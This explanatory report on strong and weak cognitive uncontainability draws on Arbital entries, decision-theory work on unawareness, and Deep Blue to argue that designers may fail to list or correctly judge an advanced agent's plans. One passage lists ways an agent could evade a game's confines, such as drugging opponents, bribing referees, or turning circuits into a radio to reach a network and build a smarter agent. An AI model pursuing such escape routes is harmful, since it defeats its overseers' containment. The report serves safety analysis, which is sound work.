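# Strong and weak cognitive uncontainability in advanced planners

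## What the two kinds of uncontainability are

Cognitive uncontainability is a term from AI safety research for a situation in which people cannot imagine, or search through, all the plans open to an agent. An agent here is anything that selects actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program or a person. A plan is a course of action the agent could take towards that goal (the literature also uses "option" and "strategy"). A domain is the setting in which the agent acts, including the rules and available actions.

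An agent is weakly uncontainable when it finds effective plans that its designers did not list but could judge correctly once someone described them. It is strongly uncontainable when its plans rely on dependable links between cause and effect that the designers do not know about, so even a full description of such a plan would not lead them to expect it to work. A more intelligent agent might show only the weak kind or both. Which of these to expect matters a good deal to anyone who has to vouch for an AI system's safety.

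*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) introduces the idea with a chess beginner who plays against a powerful program. The program is uncontainable on the board because the beginner cannot imagine everything it might do there. It is containable in the room because the beginner knows that it can only output moves and will not reach out and upset the board. If the beginner could predict exactly where the program would move, the beginner could play just as well by making those moves. The literature calls this Vinge's Principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Superior skill is the classic route to uncontainability, but a program that is worse than people overall may also be uncontainable if it searches a part of the domain that they handle badly. Yudkowsky thinks that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this second pattern.

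Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and published the entry in July 2015 on Arbital, a now defunct website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. Academic writing later adopted the term with a different meaning. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy first defines cognitive uncontainability as our inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions an intelligent system will take, even when we know its final goals. A tic-tac-toe program that picks at random among equally good moves is unpredictable in this way, but it is fully containable because anyone can list all its possible moves and prepare an answer to each. Later in the paper, Yampolskiy gives Yudkowsky's sense, in which the human mind could not conceive of all the strategies open to the system. This is the sense that matters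 for safety, because a designer who has prepared for every possible action doesn't need to predict which one the system will take.

### The air conditioner and the recognition test

Suppose someone asks a 10th-century householder how people in the 20th century might cool a house. The householder understands the problem and can offer decent answers, such as building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. If a neighbour suggested running river water over the surfaces near the bed, the idea might be new to the householder, but the householder would see at once why it should help.

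Now show the householder the blueprint of an air conditioner. The machine compresses a gas, which makes it hot, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold enough to chill the air of the room. To someone who has never heard of the relation between a gas's pressure and its temperature, or of electricity that can drive a compressor, the drawing shows a box of pipes. The householder would have no reason to expect cold air from it. Quicker thinking would not help much, because what is missing is knowledge of the world. (The century wanders between tellings. It is the 11th in Yudkowsky's 2015 entry and the 13th in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI.)

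The example suggests that we can tell the two kinds apart by asking whether the designers would expect the plan to work if they saw exactly what it was but learned no new background facts. The plan belongs to the weak kind if they would, and to the strong kind if they would not because it relies on a regularity they don't know.

The test withholds both a demonstration and an explanation. Anyone who has felt the cold air will expect it the next time, and a patient householder could learn about gases and compressors and then see why the blueprint works. Arbital's *By Editor*, an index of its entries, says in a one-line gloss that the agent "can win in ways humans can't understand in advance", which allows that humans might understand afterwards. A chimpanzee in front of an air conditioner is in a worse position, because no explanation would help it. Strong uncontainability does not require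 a machine that stands to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, and whether any machine could is a further question.

The test allows time to think. A beginner may doubt a grandmaster's quiet pawn move, but the move is still a case of the weak kind, because the beginner already knows every rule needed to check it and lacks only the calculation. Recognition can also come in degrees. The designers must give the plan a high chance of success to count as recognising it, and someone who gives a working plan one chance in twenty has failed almost as badly as someone who gives it none.

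In his entries from 2015 onwards, Yudkowsky calls the first kind simply "cognitive uncontainability" and treats the strong kind as a special case of it. This report uses the label "weak" for the first kind so that the bare term can cover both. A single agent may well have plans of both kinds in the same domain.

### What the different wordings add

The shortest definition of the strong kind, from Yudkowsky, is that the agent "knows some facts we don't" and can use them to form strategies that we would not recognise beforehand as successful. This correctly bases the difference on knowledge rather than speed or cleverness, but "facts" is too broad on its own. Suppose one of three doors is unlocked and an agent knows which. If its designers were told that it would try the middle door, they would give the plan a one in three chance of working. They lack a fact, but nothing about the plan would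 puzzle them because they fully understand doors.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI able to do something decisive that humans cannot do must know at least one thing they did not know before, namely that a certain sequence of actions leads to the wanted result. If that counts as one of the facts, every good plan that nobody had thought of, including the grandmaster's pawn move, becomes a case of strong uncontainability, and the distinction between strong and weak disappears. The recognition test avoids this because it covers only *background* facts. "This plan works" is the conclusion the designers are supposed to reach, so it cannot also be one of the premises they lack.

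Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a survey of the traits that make an AI system worth worrying about, gives a second, narrower definition, in which the agent's search may go outside the causal events we know how to model. Under this definition, the observers must be missing knowledge of how the world works, not just a particular fact such as which door is unlocked. *AGI Ruin* puts the same idea more plainly when it describes the air conditioner as exploiting "regularities of the environment" that the medieval observer does not know about. The rest of this report uses "strong" in this sense.

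Knowing a hidden regularity is still not sufficient, because the fuller definition also requires the agent to have options that let it carry out the strategies in question. A refrigeration engineer locked in a bare stone cell knows how to cool it but has no means of doing so. This requirement distinguishes what a system knows from what it can do, and a designer might try to limit either.

According to Arbital, observers who do not know all the rules of a domain may also be unable to put a low upper bound on how well the agent can do. The 10th-century householder might correctly conclude that stream water cannot make a room colder than the stream, and then take the stream's temperature as the limit for cooling houses by any method. The second conclusion is badly wrong, but nothing the householder knew would distinguish it from the first.

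### Rich domains and narrow games

Whether and how an agent can surprise its designers depends heavily on the domain it acts in. In machine learning, a domain is a class of problems with characteristic ways of solving them. An agent wins at Go by making good moves, and gets a car to its destination by turning, accelerating and braking. Arbital's *Real-world domain* describes a hypothetical robotic driver that instead runs a hedge fund and uses the profits to hire a human chauffeur. A standard robotic driver handles even deer on the road and burst tyres by steering and changing speed. Running a hedge fund is an option only when the domain is the whole real world.

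A domain is *rich*, relative to a given observer, to the extent that its space of possible plans is too large and irregular for the observer to search for all the best ones, and that the observer cannot easily use its known rules to rule out that some event will occur or that an agent will reach some goal. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?*, an explainer for the general public, joins these two conditions with "or", which makes chess rich because nobody can find the best strategies by search. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky says that chess is not rich if this means "logical" chess, a thought experiment in which the universe contains only a board and two players, and the rules of the game are the laws of physics.

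The disagreement is useful because chess meets the first condition but not the second. Logical chess is far too large to search, so a strong player can always produce a plan that a weaker one had not considered. But both players know every rule, and there is no hidden regularity for a plan to exploit. The first condition is therefore enough to allow weak uncontainability. Strong uncontainability needs something like the second, and Arbital states directly that rich domains are more likely to have rules or properties that we do not know, and so to be strongly uncontainable.

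A large space of options does not guarantee surprises. Arbital gives another account of richness, in which extra computing power must keep yielding improvements, large or small, on the best plan so far. Guessing a long random password fails this requirement. The space of guesses is enormous, but a wrong guess gives no hint of a better one, so greater intelligence might not help.

Domains thus fall along a spectrum. From narrowest to broadest, it runs through logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical Go, tic-tac-toe as people actually play it, the human brain, the Internet and the real world. Tic-tac-toe between people ranks above logical Go because it involves a real opponent in a real room.

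Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* makes the same point by listing ways to win a real-world game of chess. A player can choose a move that is especially likely to fool this particular opponent, annoy the opponent, or try to induce a memory lapse. The player can also offer candy or promise to lose future games, drug or shoot the opponent, switch the pieces while nobody is looking, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. A machine could make badly designed circuits act as a radio, connect to a nearby wireless network, and build a smarter agent there. The last entry is any entirely different way to achieve whatever winning was meant to accomplish.

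Readers can see why almost every plan on this list would help. Anyone who hears "drug the opponent" will expect it to work, so it is an example of the weak kind. A designer who thought only about chess moves would miss it but understand it immediately on hearing it. The radio is closer to the strong kind, but only for readers who do not know that currents in a wire can emit radio waves. Most of the plans are recognisable because people writing examples for others to understand will mostly choose plans that pass the recognition test. Only the final catch-all entry leaves room for a plan that readers could not have recognised.

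Yudkowsky takes the idea that every game sits inside a rich world as far as possible. Since a pebble thrown on Earth exerts a pull on the Moon, he argues, everything interacts with everything, and an indisputably narrow domain exists only in imagination. A working note in Arbital sensibly adds that not every interaction gives an agent a usable option. The pebble's pull is real, but it seems useless because no agent could isolate an effect that it could control. The same entry replaces its vague "almost all" with a number. It proposes that we give any superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of being cognitively uncontainable if its options go beyond those of a machine that reports on what the standard axioms of set theory can prove. That figure is stipulated rather than calculated, and it concerns uncontainability in general, not the strong kind.

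### Relative to whom, and able to do what

Both kinds of uncontainability depend on the observer and the domain as well as the agent. A chess program that a beginner cannot contain may be much less mysterious to a grandmaster, and an air conditioner is no longer strongly uncontainable once the observer has learned some physics. No agent is uncontainable in every domain, since even a perfect player of logical tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Yudkowsky adds that this guarantee fails if the player can act outside the game, for example by turning its transistors into a radio and paying a bystander to punch the human. A claim that a system is strongly uncontainable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the setting and the observers, including their knowledge and tools.

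Both kinds also concern what an agent can find, not what it will choose. A surgeon knows ways to kill a patient that the patient would not recognise as dangerous even from an exact description, but does not use them. The surgeon is strongly uncontainable relative to the patient, yet quite trustworthy. Arbital bases its notion of "advanced safety" on this distinction, holding that a really safe agent could do anything and would choose to do what its programmer wants. Conversely, an agent with bad aims may be easy to contain if its abilities are modest.

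Designers care about the distinction because many safety claims rest on a list of what a system might do. For each entry, engineers show that a safeguard blocks it or that it would do no harm. Either kind of uncontainability can leave plans off the list. A reviewer who comes across a missing plan can see that it belongs there if the uncontainability is weak, but if it is strong, the plan may look as if it would never work.

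## A formal model of unlisted plans and unknown causes

The recognition test deals with one plan at a time, whereas a safety claim usually covers every plan. To see how such a claim can fail, suppose the designers have a list of plans, L, and a world model, which describes how actions lead to outcomes. Let A be the set of plans the agent can actually carry out. For any plan p, let V(p) be what the plan would achieve and M(p) be what the designers' model predicts once they have an exact description of p.

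The designers want to claim that V(p) ≤ b for every plan p in A, where b is some limit. They can check only that M(p) ≤ b for the plans in L. To infer the claim from this check, they need the list L to contain every plan that matters and the model M to underestimate none of them. (Listing plans that the agent cannot carry out only wastes effort.) Either condition can hold without the other, so whether a plan is on the list and whether the model underestimates it are separate questions.

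| | The model values the plan correctly once described | The model values it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **On the list** | Anticipated | Listed but misjudged |
| **Not on the list** | Weak uncontainability | Strong uncontainability |

The right-hand column includes errors from any source, such as a miscopied measurement, but an unlisted plan counts as strong only if the error comes from an unknown causal regularity.

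### Cooling a house, with numbers

Suppose the designers want to know how much anyone could cool a house. They list shade and stream water. They have not thought of the air conditioner or the wind tower, a tall shaft that catches the breeze and sends it down into the rooms. The figures below are invented and are in degrees of cooling.

| Plan | On the list? | Designers' model, once the plan is described | Actual cooling |
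|---|---|---|---|
| Shade | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Stream water | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Wind tower | No | 8 | 8 |
| Air conditioner | No | 0 | 15 |

The designers look at their list, leave a small margin, and claim that nothing cools by more than 5 degrees. Shade and stream water both stay within the limit. The wind tower exceeds it, but the designers withdraw the claim once the tower is described to them, because their own model predicts 8 degrees of cooling. The air conditioner exceeds the limit by much more, but describing it to the designers doesn't change their claim. They calculate that a box of pipes cools by 0 degrees and count it as another plan that stays under 5.

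If someone described every possible plan to these designers, their estimate of the best achievable cooling would rise from 4 degrees to 8. The true figure is 15, so a complete list of plans would correct only 4 of the 11 degrees by which they were originally wrong. The other 7 degrees of error come from their model.

The top right cell is easy to miss. Suppose a visitor shows the designers the air conditioner blueprint, and they add it to the list with a 0 beside it. They also add the wind tower and raise their limit to 9 degrees. The list is now complete and they have checked every entry, but the claim is still false. Adding the air conditioner to the list moved it up a row in the table, but it stayed in the right-hand column.

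Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, recall a historical case of this kind. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew they were putting out water, but they saw no harm in it because they did not know how the disease spread. Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that far exceeded its predicted yield, is another case of a plan that was listed but misjudged.

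### Unknown rules and unfinished calculations

M(p) must stand for what the designers' model implies, which may differ from the designers' first guess about the plan. Suppose the effect of the wind tower depends on its height, the breeze and the size of the rooms, and it takes a week of arithmetic to calculate that the effect is 8. A designer in a hurry might guess 1. The guess is wrong, but the model already contains everything needed to correct it, so the tower is still a case of weak uncontainability, as is every surprise in logical chess.

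This may make no difference to the decision itself, because a designer who guesses 1 and one who correctly computes 0 from a faulty model will both approve a false limit. But more time or a faster computer would fix the unfinished calculation, while correcting the faulty model would take an experiment or someone who already knows.

### How long to search for a missing plan

Computer scientists and economists study related problems under the name "unawareness". Most of their models describe a decision maker who is unaware of her own options, whereas the designers here are unaware of the planner's. Some of the mathematics also applies here if we treat the decision maker as a designer looking for gaps in the list of plans.

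A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of choice over time, consisting of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such move. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) drop the usual assumption that the decision maker knows all the actions. She can take only the actions she is aware of, plus one called *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance that exploring succeeds if j actions remain undiscovered and her previous t − 1 attempts in that state have failed.

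How this chance changes over time depends on the search. When someone feels for the power button on a new phone, her chance rises with each spot she eliminates. If she tests spots at random, it stays constant. When someone looks for a proof, her chance falls the longer she fails, because each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists.

The decision maker can learn to play near-optimally if, for any margin of error and any risk of failure, however small, she can eventually get within that margin of the best achievable average reward while running no more than that risk. Whether she can do this depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) and so on, where only one action is left to find. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm that Halpern and colleagues call URMAX will learn near-optimal play. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee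 it when the missing actions would improve on the known ones. That holds even if she knows how many actions there are and what the highest reward is. (If there is only one state, the impossibility result uses D(j, t) instead, with j the number of actions she is missing.)

Their worked example has one missing action, and the probability of discovering it on attempt t is 1/(t + 1)², or 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The probability that she has still found nothing after t attempts is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)). That is 0.75 after one attempt, about 0.55 after ten and about 0.505 after a hundred, and it never falls to one half. If the chances of discovery were instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of having found nothing would be 1/(t + 1), which is under 1% after a hundred attempts and keeps shrinking toward zero.

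The difference matters to a team that has searched for missing plans and found none. Suppose the team began with even odds that exactly one plan was missing. After a hundred failed attempts, it should still put the chance at about one in three under the first pattern, but at only about one in a hundred under the second. To judge how strongly the failed search counts against a missing plan, the team has to know the discovery probability, which the model takes as given.

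Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, restate the condition for learning in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical algorithm. The sum of the discovery probabilities over the first T attempts must grow at least as fast as some multiple of the logarithm of T. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on just meet this condition. Rong and colleagues also applied the framework to a humanoid robot, which learned to walk forwards and backwards, though only some of its gaits resembled human walking.

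The theory comes closest to the designers' position in these robot examples. Most humanoid robots have more than 20 degrees of freedom, and Halpern and colleagues suggest thinking of the designer as unaware of the actions the machine can perform. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) describes a method in which an expert's advice reveals the missing actions and variables, so the learner doesn't have to search alone. The method handles about a million states, compared with about a thousand for the earlier approach based on random discovery.

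The explore action covers thinking as well as physical tests. In chess it means only thinking, and one example in *MDPs with Unawareness* is a search for a proof that P ≠ NP, where the decision maker may know exactly what success is worth and lack only the proof. The framework can therefore represent unfinished calculation. It does not distinguish the wind tower from the air conditioner, because the effects of any newly discovered action are unknown until the decision maker learns them by trying it many times. The framework does not represent whether she expects the action to work before she tries it. Designers who must approve a system before it acts cannot try each plan first.

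### New acts, new consequences and new links

Ordinary Bayesian learning rules possibilities out. It cannot add a possibility that nobody had considered, or revive one that has probability zero. Karni and Vierø (2013) provide rules for both. They begin with the acts a person believes are available and the consequences she believes could follow. A state assigns one consequence to every act. For example, two acts (shade and stream water) and two consequences (a warm room and a cool room) give four states.

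What happens next depends on what she discovers.

- **A new act.** She hears of the wind tower. There are now eight states, because each old state splits according to whether the tower leaves the room warm or cool. The parts share out the probability of the old state, so her beliefs about shade and stream water stay as they were.
- **A new consequence.** She learns that a room can freeze. Two acts with three possible consequences make nine states. The five new states take some of the probability, and the four old ones shrink in proportion.
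- **A new link.** She learns that an act she already knew can have a consequence she thought impossible for it. No states are added, but some that had probability zero now have more, and the rest shrink in proportion.

Under all of these rules, the old states keep their relative odds. If she gave one state 60% and another 20%, and the new states receive 10% of the total probability, the two fall to 54% and 18%, which is still three to one. Bayesian learning preserves the odds among the remaining possibilities when it removes others, and these rules do the same when adding possibilities, hence the name "reverse Bayesianism". The theory does not determine how much probability the new states should receive. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine a person's starting probabilities either.

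The theory covers both of the questions above, since a new act fills a gap in the list and a new link corrects the model. However, its categories do not quite match the recognition test. Its examples of new acts include both option trading and Fermi's nuclear chain reaction. A merchant who had never heard of options could see their use from a description, but a physicist of 1850 who saw the plans for a reactor would have had no reason to expect heat from it. The theory can represent a plan of the strong kind only as two discoveries. The person first adds the act while still giving zero probability to the states in which it works, and later learns of the link.

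The stage between those discoveries is dangerous because she is so sure. Someone who is unaware of an event has no opinion on whether it will happen. But Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who gives it probability zero is certain it won't happen, and would bet her entire wealth on that. Designers who have written 0 beside the box of pipes have this kind of certainty.

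Karni and Vierø's theory can model missing acts and unknown rules, but not a chess player who knows the rules and hasn't finished calculating. It attributes unawareness to limits of language rather than of reasoning, so a person who can describe a state has already drawn every conclusion about it.

### Should the old odds survive?

Philosophers and economists have since disputed whether a person who discovers something new should keep the relative odds she gave to the old possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality does not require this in general, because new awareness can change how old propositions bear on one another. The cooling example supports them, since a householder who learns that evaporating water carries off heat gains a new reason to expect more cooling from the stream than from shade, although both were already on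 the list.

Schipper shows that even slight doubt about one's starting beliefs can make a person break the rule. Suppose she is 90% confident in one set of probabilities and 10% confident in another, and acts on whichever she trusts most. A new idea then splits the first set into ten more detailed versions with 9% each, while the second has only one detailed version, which keeps the full 10%. She now acts on the second, and to an outsider her old odds seem to have changed for no reason. Schipper thinks the rule is more plausible for ordinary discoveries than for transformative ones. If so, it is least reliable for strongly uncontainable plans, since these involve a new regularity that may affect much else.

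Others have tried to repair or replace the rule. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) generalises it so that a person can learn ordinary facts while becoming aware of new possibilities, which may explain some changes in the odds. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues instead that orthodox Bayesianism can handle new possibilities by treating them as finer divisions of old ones. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies reverse Bayesianism to someone who keeps drawing samples and expects that she may meet a kind of object she has never seen.

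This dispute is secondary for the designers because it concerns what they should believe after a discovery, and a safety claim has to hold before any discovery is made.

### How a wrong model can last

The most recent work, *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026), deals directly with the right-hand column of the table. It studies an agent who chooses actions using a causal model that may be wrong, and who revises the model when she sees something it cannot explain. The first example is the story of a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. The governor's model includes hunting but not the possibility that people will breed snakes for the money. On a scale from 0 to 2, the governor expects the snake population to fall from 1 to 0, but it rises to 2. The governor expects a payoff of −1, better than the −2 from doing nothing, but gets −5.

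The governor's list included the bounty, but the governor's model was wrong. The governor discovered the mistake by acting on the model and seeing a result that was impossible under it. In another example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun would not otherwise rise. The sun always rises, so the belief survives. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the action that seems best never produces evidence that would change the agent's mind.

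A false zero in the designers' list can last in the same way. People who are sure that a box of pipes cools nothing have no reason to build one, so they never see the result that would correct them. An agent that knows the box would work may be the first to build it.

More evidence does not always help. An agent who considers only two models, both wrong, may switch between two actions forever. Halpern and colleagues therefore add a version in which the agent suspects that her models are incomplete but does not know what they lack. She gives each action a probability of producing a surprise and assigns a single value to all surprises. Designers could use this version to acknowledge that their own model may be incomplete. The probabilities and the value would still be guesses, and the formula does not show which zero on the list is wrong.

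### When the observer is the one who is unaware

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. Most of the economics of contracts that deals with unawareness makes the agent the less aware of the two. In a small part of it, the principal is less aware, as the designers are here. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) studies a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions. The agent may reveal others before the principal decides what to permit.

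If the principal knew every action, she could equally well list the permitted ones or the forbidden ones. When she does not, a list of forbidden actions would allow anything she failed to imagine, so she lists the permitted ones. The agent can still exploit her ignorance. In the model, the agent always prefers a higher action than she does, and she responds by setting a cap. Under some conditions, the agent benefits from hiding the moderate actions around the cap she would ideally choose. This leaves a gap in the actions she knows about, and she permits an action above the gap that she would have forbidden had she known all the alternatives.

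Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, find that whether an informed party corrects the principal depends on who gains. In their model, the principal buys goods from a supplier and has not considered all the costs the supplier might have. If she has overlooked only high costs, a supplier with such costs has reason to tell her, since otherwise her offer would be too low to accept. If she has overlooked only low costs, no supplier tells her.

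Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, models a more defensive principal. She knows some of the agent's actions, accepts that there may be others, and judges each contract by the worst result it could give her, whatever those others are. Under fairly general assumptions, the best contract is then linear in output. She never needs to describe the unknown actions, so the model does not need to specify whether she would recognise one.

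It doesn't come up for Auster and Pavoni either, who assume that the principal "fully understands the options that are revealed to her". Their model covers the wind tower but not the air conditioner. To include the air conditioner as the designers would encounter it, a theorist would have to combine this better-informed agent with a principal whose causal model is as faulty as the cobra governor's.

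## Why superhuman skill implies unlisted plans

The formal model does not establish whether an agent has plans that its designers left off their list. The simplest reason to expect such plans is that the agent outperforms its designers. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument behind Vinge's Principle has five steps when applied to Deep Blue.

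1. Suppose a club player could say, in any position, exactly which move Deep Blue would make.
2. Whenever she faced such a position herself, she could make that move.
3. Her results would then be as good as Deep Blue's.
4. In fact, her results are much worse.
5. So in at least some positions, she cannot say which move Deep Blue will make.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this conclusion to domains too complicated for perfect play and to people who predict without a machine. Deep Blue's programmers were in the same position as the club player. To write a program that played better than they did, they had to give up the ability to work out its exact moves in their heads.

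The idea began as a problem for novelists. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vernor Vinge as saying that he never wrote the story he thought important, which was about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A novelist can call a character a genius, but still has to think of the genius's decisions.

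The club player can list every legal move in a position, since there are often only a few dozen, even if she can't predict which one Deep Blue will play. She can't list every plan, because if each side has 20 options per turn, there are about ten trillion ways to play the next five moves on both sides. She can only list some of them, and she will choose plans that look good to her. Deep Blue's winning plan is either missing from her list or rated too low, because if she had listed it and rated it correctly, she would play it herself.

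The argument does not show how many moves she will fail to foresee. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 over six games. He may have foreseen most of its moves and lost because of the few he missed.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, the club player has to say how likely each legal move is. There are 20, and she has no idea which one it will choose, so she gives each a 5% chance. Her forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that moves she gives a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, but she can achieve this without knowing any chess. Arbital then introduces RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using her percentages. In any given position, she would make the same forecast for either player, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

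This is possible because the 5% describes how RandomBlue chooses its moves, whereas for Deep Blue it describes her own ignorance of which move is best. To simplify, suppose that every position has exactly one best move, that Deep Blue always finds it, and that she can never tell which it is. She is right to assign 5% to every move by either player. But RandomBlue has only one chance in 8,000 of finding the best move three times in a row, while Deep Blue is certain to do so. If she had unlimited power to calculate, she would assign 100% to the best move, and RandomBlue, using her percentages, would play as well as Deep Blue.

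When she gives every move a 5% chance, no move can be especially surprising, so suppose instead that she thinks some moves are better than others. She scores each move out of 100 by how good the resulting position would be for Deep Blue, giving an obvious capture 70 and a quiet rook move 40. She thinks there is a 60% chance that Deep Blue will capture and a 1% chance that it will move the rook, but it moves the rook.

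Deep Blue plays the move that it estimates will give it the best chance of winning, so it must have rated the rook move above every other legal move, including the capture. If the club player was right to give the capture 70, the rook move is worth more than 70, and she is in more trouble than she thought. She may have overrated the capture, but she is unlikely to have overrated every other move as well. She should therefore mainly raise her estimate of the rook move.

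If RandomBlue makes the same rook move, she learns nothing about how good it is. The one-in-a-hundred chance came up, and her opponent got a 40 when it could have had a 70, so she now expects to win sooner.

How she interprets the surprise depends on how far she trusts her opponent's skill. If she suspected a fault in Deep Blue's program, she could not tell from the surprise alone whether the rook move was a brilliant idea or a blunder. People who watch an unfamiliar AI system do something odd may face the same difficulty.

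### Predicting the result but not the moves

Someone facing a planner like Deep Blue experiences Vingean uncertainty. AISafety.info's *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes this as not knowing which choices the agent will make or how they will achieve its goal, but knowing that they will achieve it.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, compares Kasparov with Mr. G, a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a chess player to tell them apart, so he would guess the same moves for both. His belief that Kasparov is better amounts to a prediction that a game between them will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. He also describes a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't guess a single turn but is confident of arriving, provided that the friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city.

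Readers of the essay objected that much simpler things behave the same way. Nobody can predict a pinball's path through the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, although nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and who is in the room. Another reader replied that the pinball differs from Kasparov because the chances of each bounce are enough to calculate that the ball will reach the bottom, while the chances of Kasparov's individual moves are not enough to show that he will win.

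The thermostat is the better comparison because it also selects its actions for their result. A system does not need much intelligence to reach a predictable outcome through unpredictable steps. With Deep Blue, however, greater skill makes the moves harder for the club player to foresee and victory more certain.

This kind of foresight is only limited help to designers who want to guarantee an upper limit. *Vingean Agency*, an essay that develops the idea, describes Bob, who believes Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He can't predict her actions, but he expects them to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. That gives him a minimum for what Alice will achieve, but the designers need a maximum. If they know only about shade and stream water, they can be confident that a better planner who wants a cool house will cool it by at least 4 degrees, but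 they have no grounds for saying that the planner will cool it by less than 5.

Bob's prediction also covers only the outcome Alice is aiming for. The passenger knows the car will reach the airport but not whether the friend will run red lights on the way. Yampolskiy holds that the great majority of paths to any desirable state of the world are unsafe, most of them because of side effects.

### Where better thinking does not help

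The argument starts from superior results, so it does not apply where superior results are impossible. This is true of tic-tac-toe, where players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, few enough for people to have worked out perfect play. At 20 options per turn, chess has more possible sequences than that by the fifth move, counting each player's moves separately. According to AISafety.info, a practical sign that a domain still has room for surprise is that people continue to discover better strategies in it.

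A domain can also be enormous and still leave no room for skill. Suppose a safe opens only to a random ten-digit code, and the only possible action is to type in guesses at one per second. Finding the code will take about 160 years on average, even for a genius, because a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was. An observer could not write out all ten billion guesses, but she can cover them with the single entry "type a code", and she knows that this will almost certainly fail on any given day.

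*Strong uncontainability* raises the related open question of whether designers could confine an AI system so tightly that its remaining options are "too small and flat" to contain anything interesting. It is hard to be sure that the system has no other options. Someone without the combination to a real safe, for example, might still open it by removing the hinges or persuading the owner.

Greater intelligence does not guarantee unlisted plans in every domain. The agent must also get better results, and get them by choosing better plans. A courier with a faster van, for example, can deliver twice as many parcels on a route everyone already knows.

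### Surprise without superior skill

The converse fails too, since an agent doesn't need to be better than us to surprise us. RandomBlue plays badly, but its moves are as hard for the club player to forecast as Deep Blue's. The forum post *More on predicting agents* treats prediction as pattern matching. In its model, an agent's actions follow a polynomial of degree k, and a predictor can represent polynomials only up to degree j. The predictor can in principle forecast the agent perfectly if j is greater than k, but will usually make mistakes if j is less than k. For example, a predictor limited to straight lines cannot follow a parabola. An agent can be unpredictable in this model even if its actions achieve nothing.

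Pure noise rarely produces an effective plan, though. The more important case is Yudkowsky's weaker program that searches where people do not. Suppose the club player considers only captures and checks, while a weak program also samples a few quiet moves. The program will sometimes find a strong quiet move that she never considered, even though it loses most of its games. Simple evolutionary searches have similarly surprised their designers. So even when a system is generally weak, the list of its plans may be incomplete.

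### More time, misjudged plans and general tendencies

A reader of Arbital's entry objects that a person could predict Deep Blue perfectly by carrying out its computations on paper, so the machine is faster than people but no more competent. The objection is right in principle, but in practice the computations are too long to do by hand. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the system examined an average of 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the 1997 match, or about 23 billion positions in a three-minute search. Someone who checked one position per second without stopping would need about 720 years to predict one move. One second per position is itself optimistic, because the chip that evaluated positions recognised some 8,000 features.

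The objection does show that unpredictability is relative to the observer's resources. *Vingean Agency* accepts this, since Alice stops being unpredictable in the relevant way once Bob becomes smarter than she is. This relativity also fits weak uncontainability, because the recognition test allows time to think.

Designers could also run a copy of Deep Blue to see what it does in any position they give it, but to list its moves in advance they would have to try every position an opponent might bring about. Outside chess, the inputs are even harder to anticipate. Arbital points out that whoever approves a new agent must do so without knowing exactly what it will perceive, what internal state it will be in or what it will do.

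A comment on *More on predicting agents* challenges the inference that an agent who can predict another must be equally skilled. In its example, Alice favours teamwork and Bob favours independence. Each knows the other's preference and can predict what the other will do, but thinks their own way is better and sticks to it. One of them may do worse despite predicting everything correctly.

In chess, the club player can answer this objection by looking at results. If she could predict Deep Blue's moves and saw that it kept winning, she could copy them even when they looked wrong to her. But designers who must approve a plan before anyone has tried it have no results to look at. If an agent does better than they would because it chooses better, they can conclude only that they either failed to list its plan or listed it and undervalued it. They may have undervalued it because they hadn't finished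 the calculation or because their model of the world was wrong.

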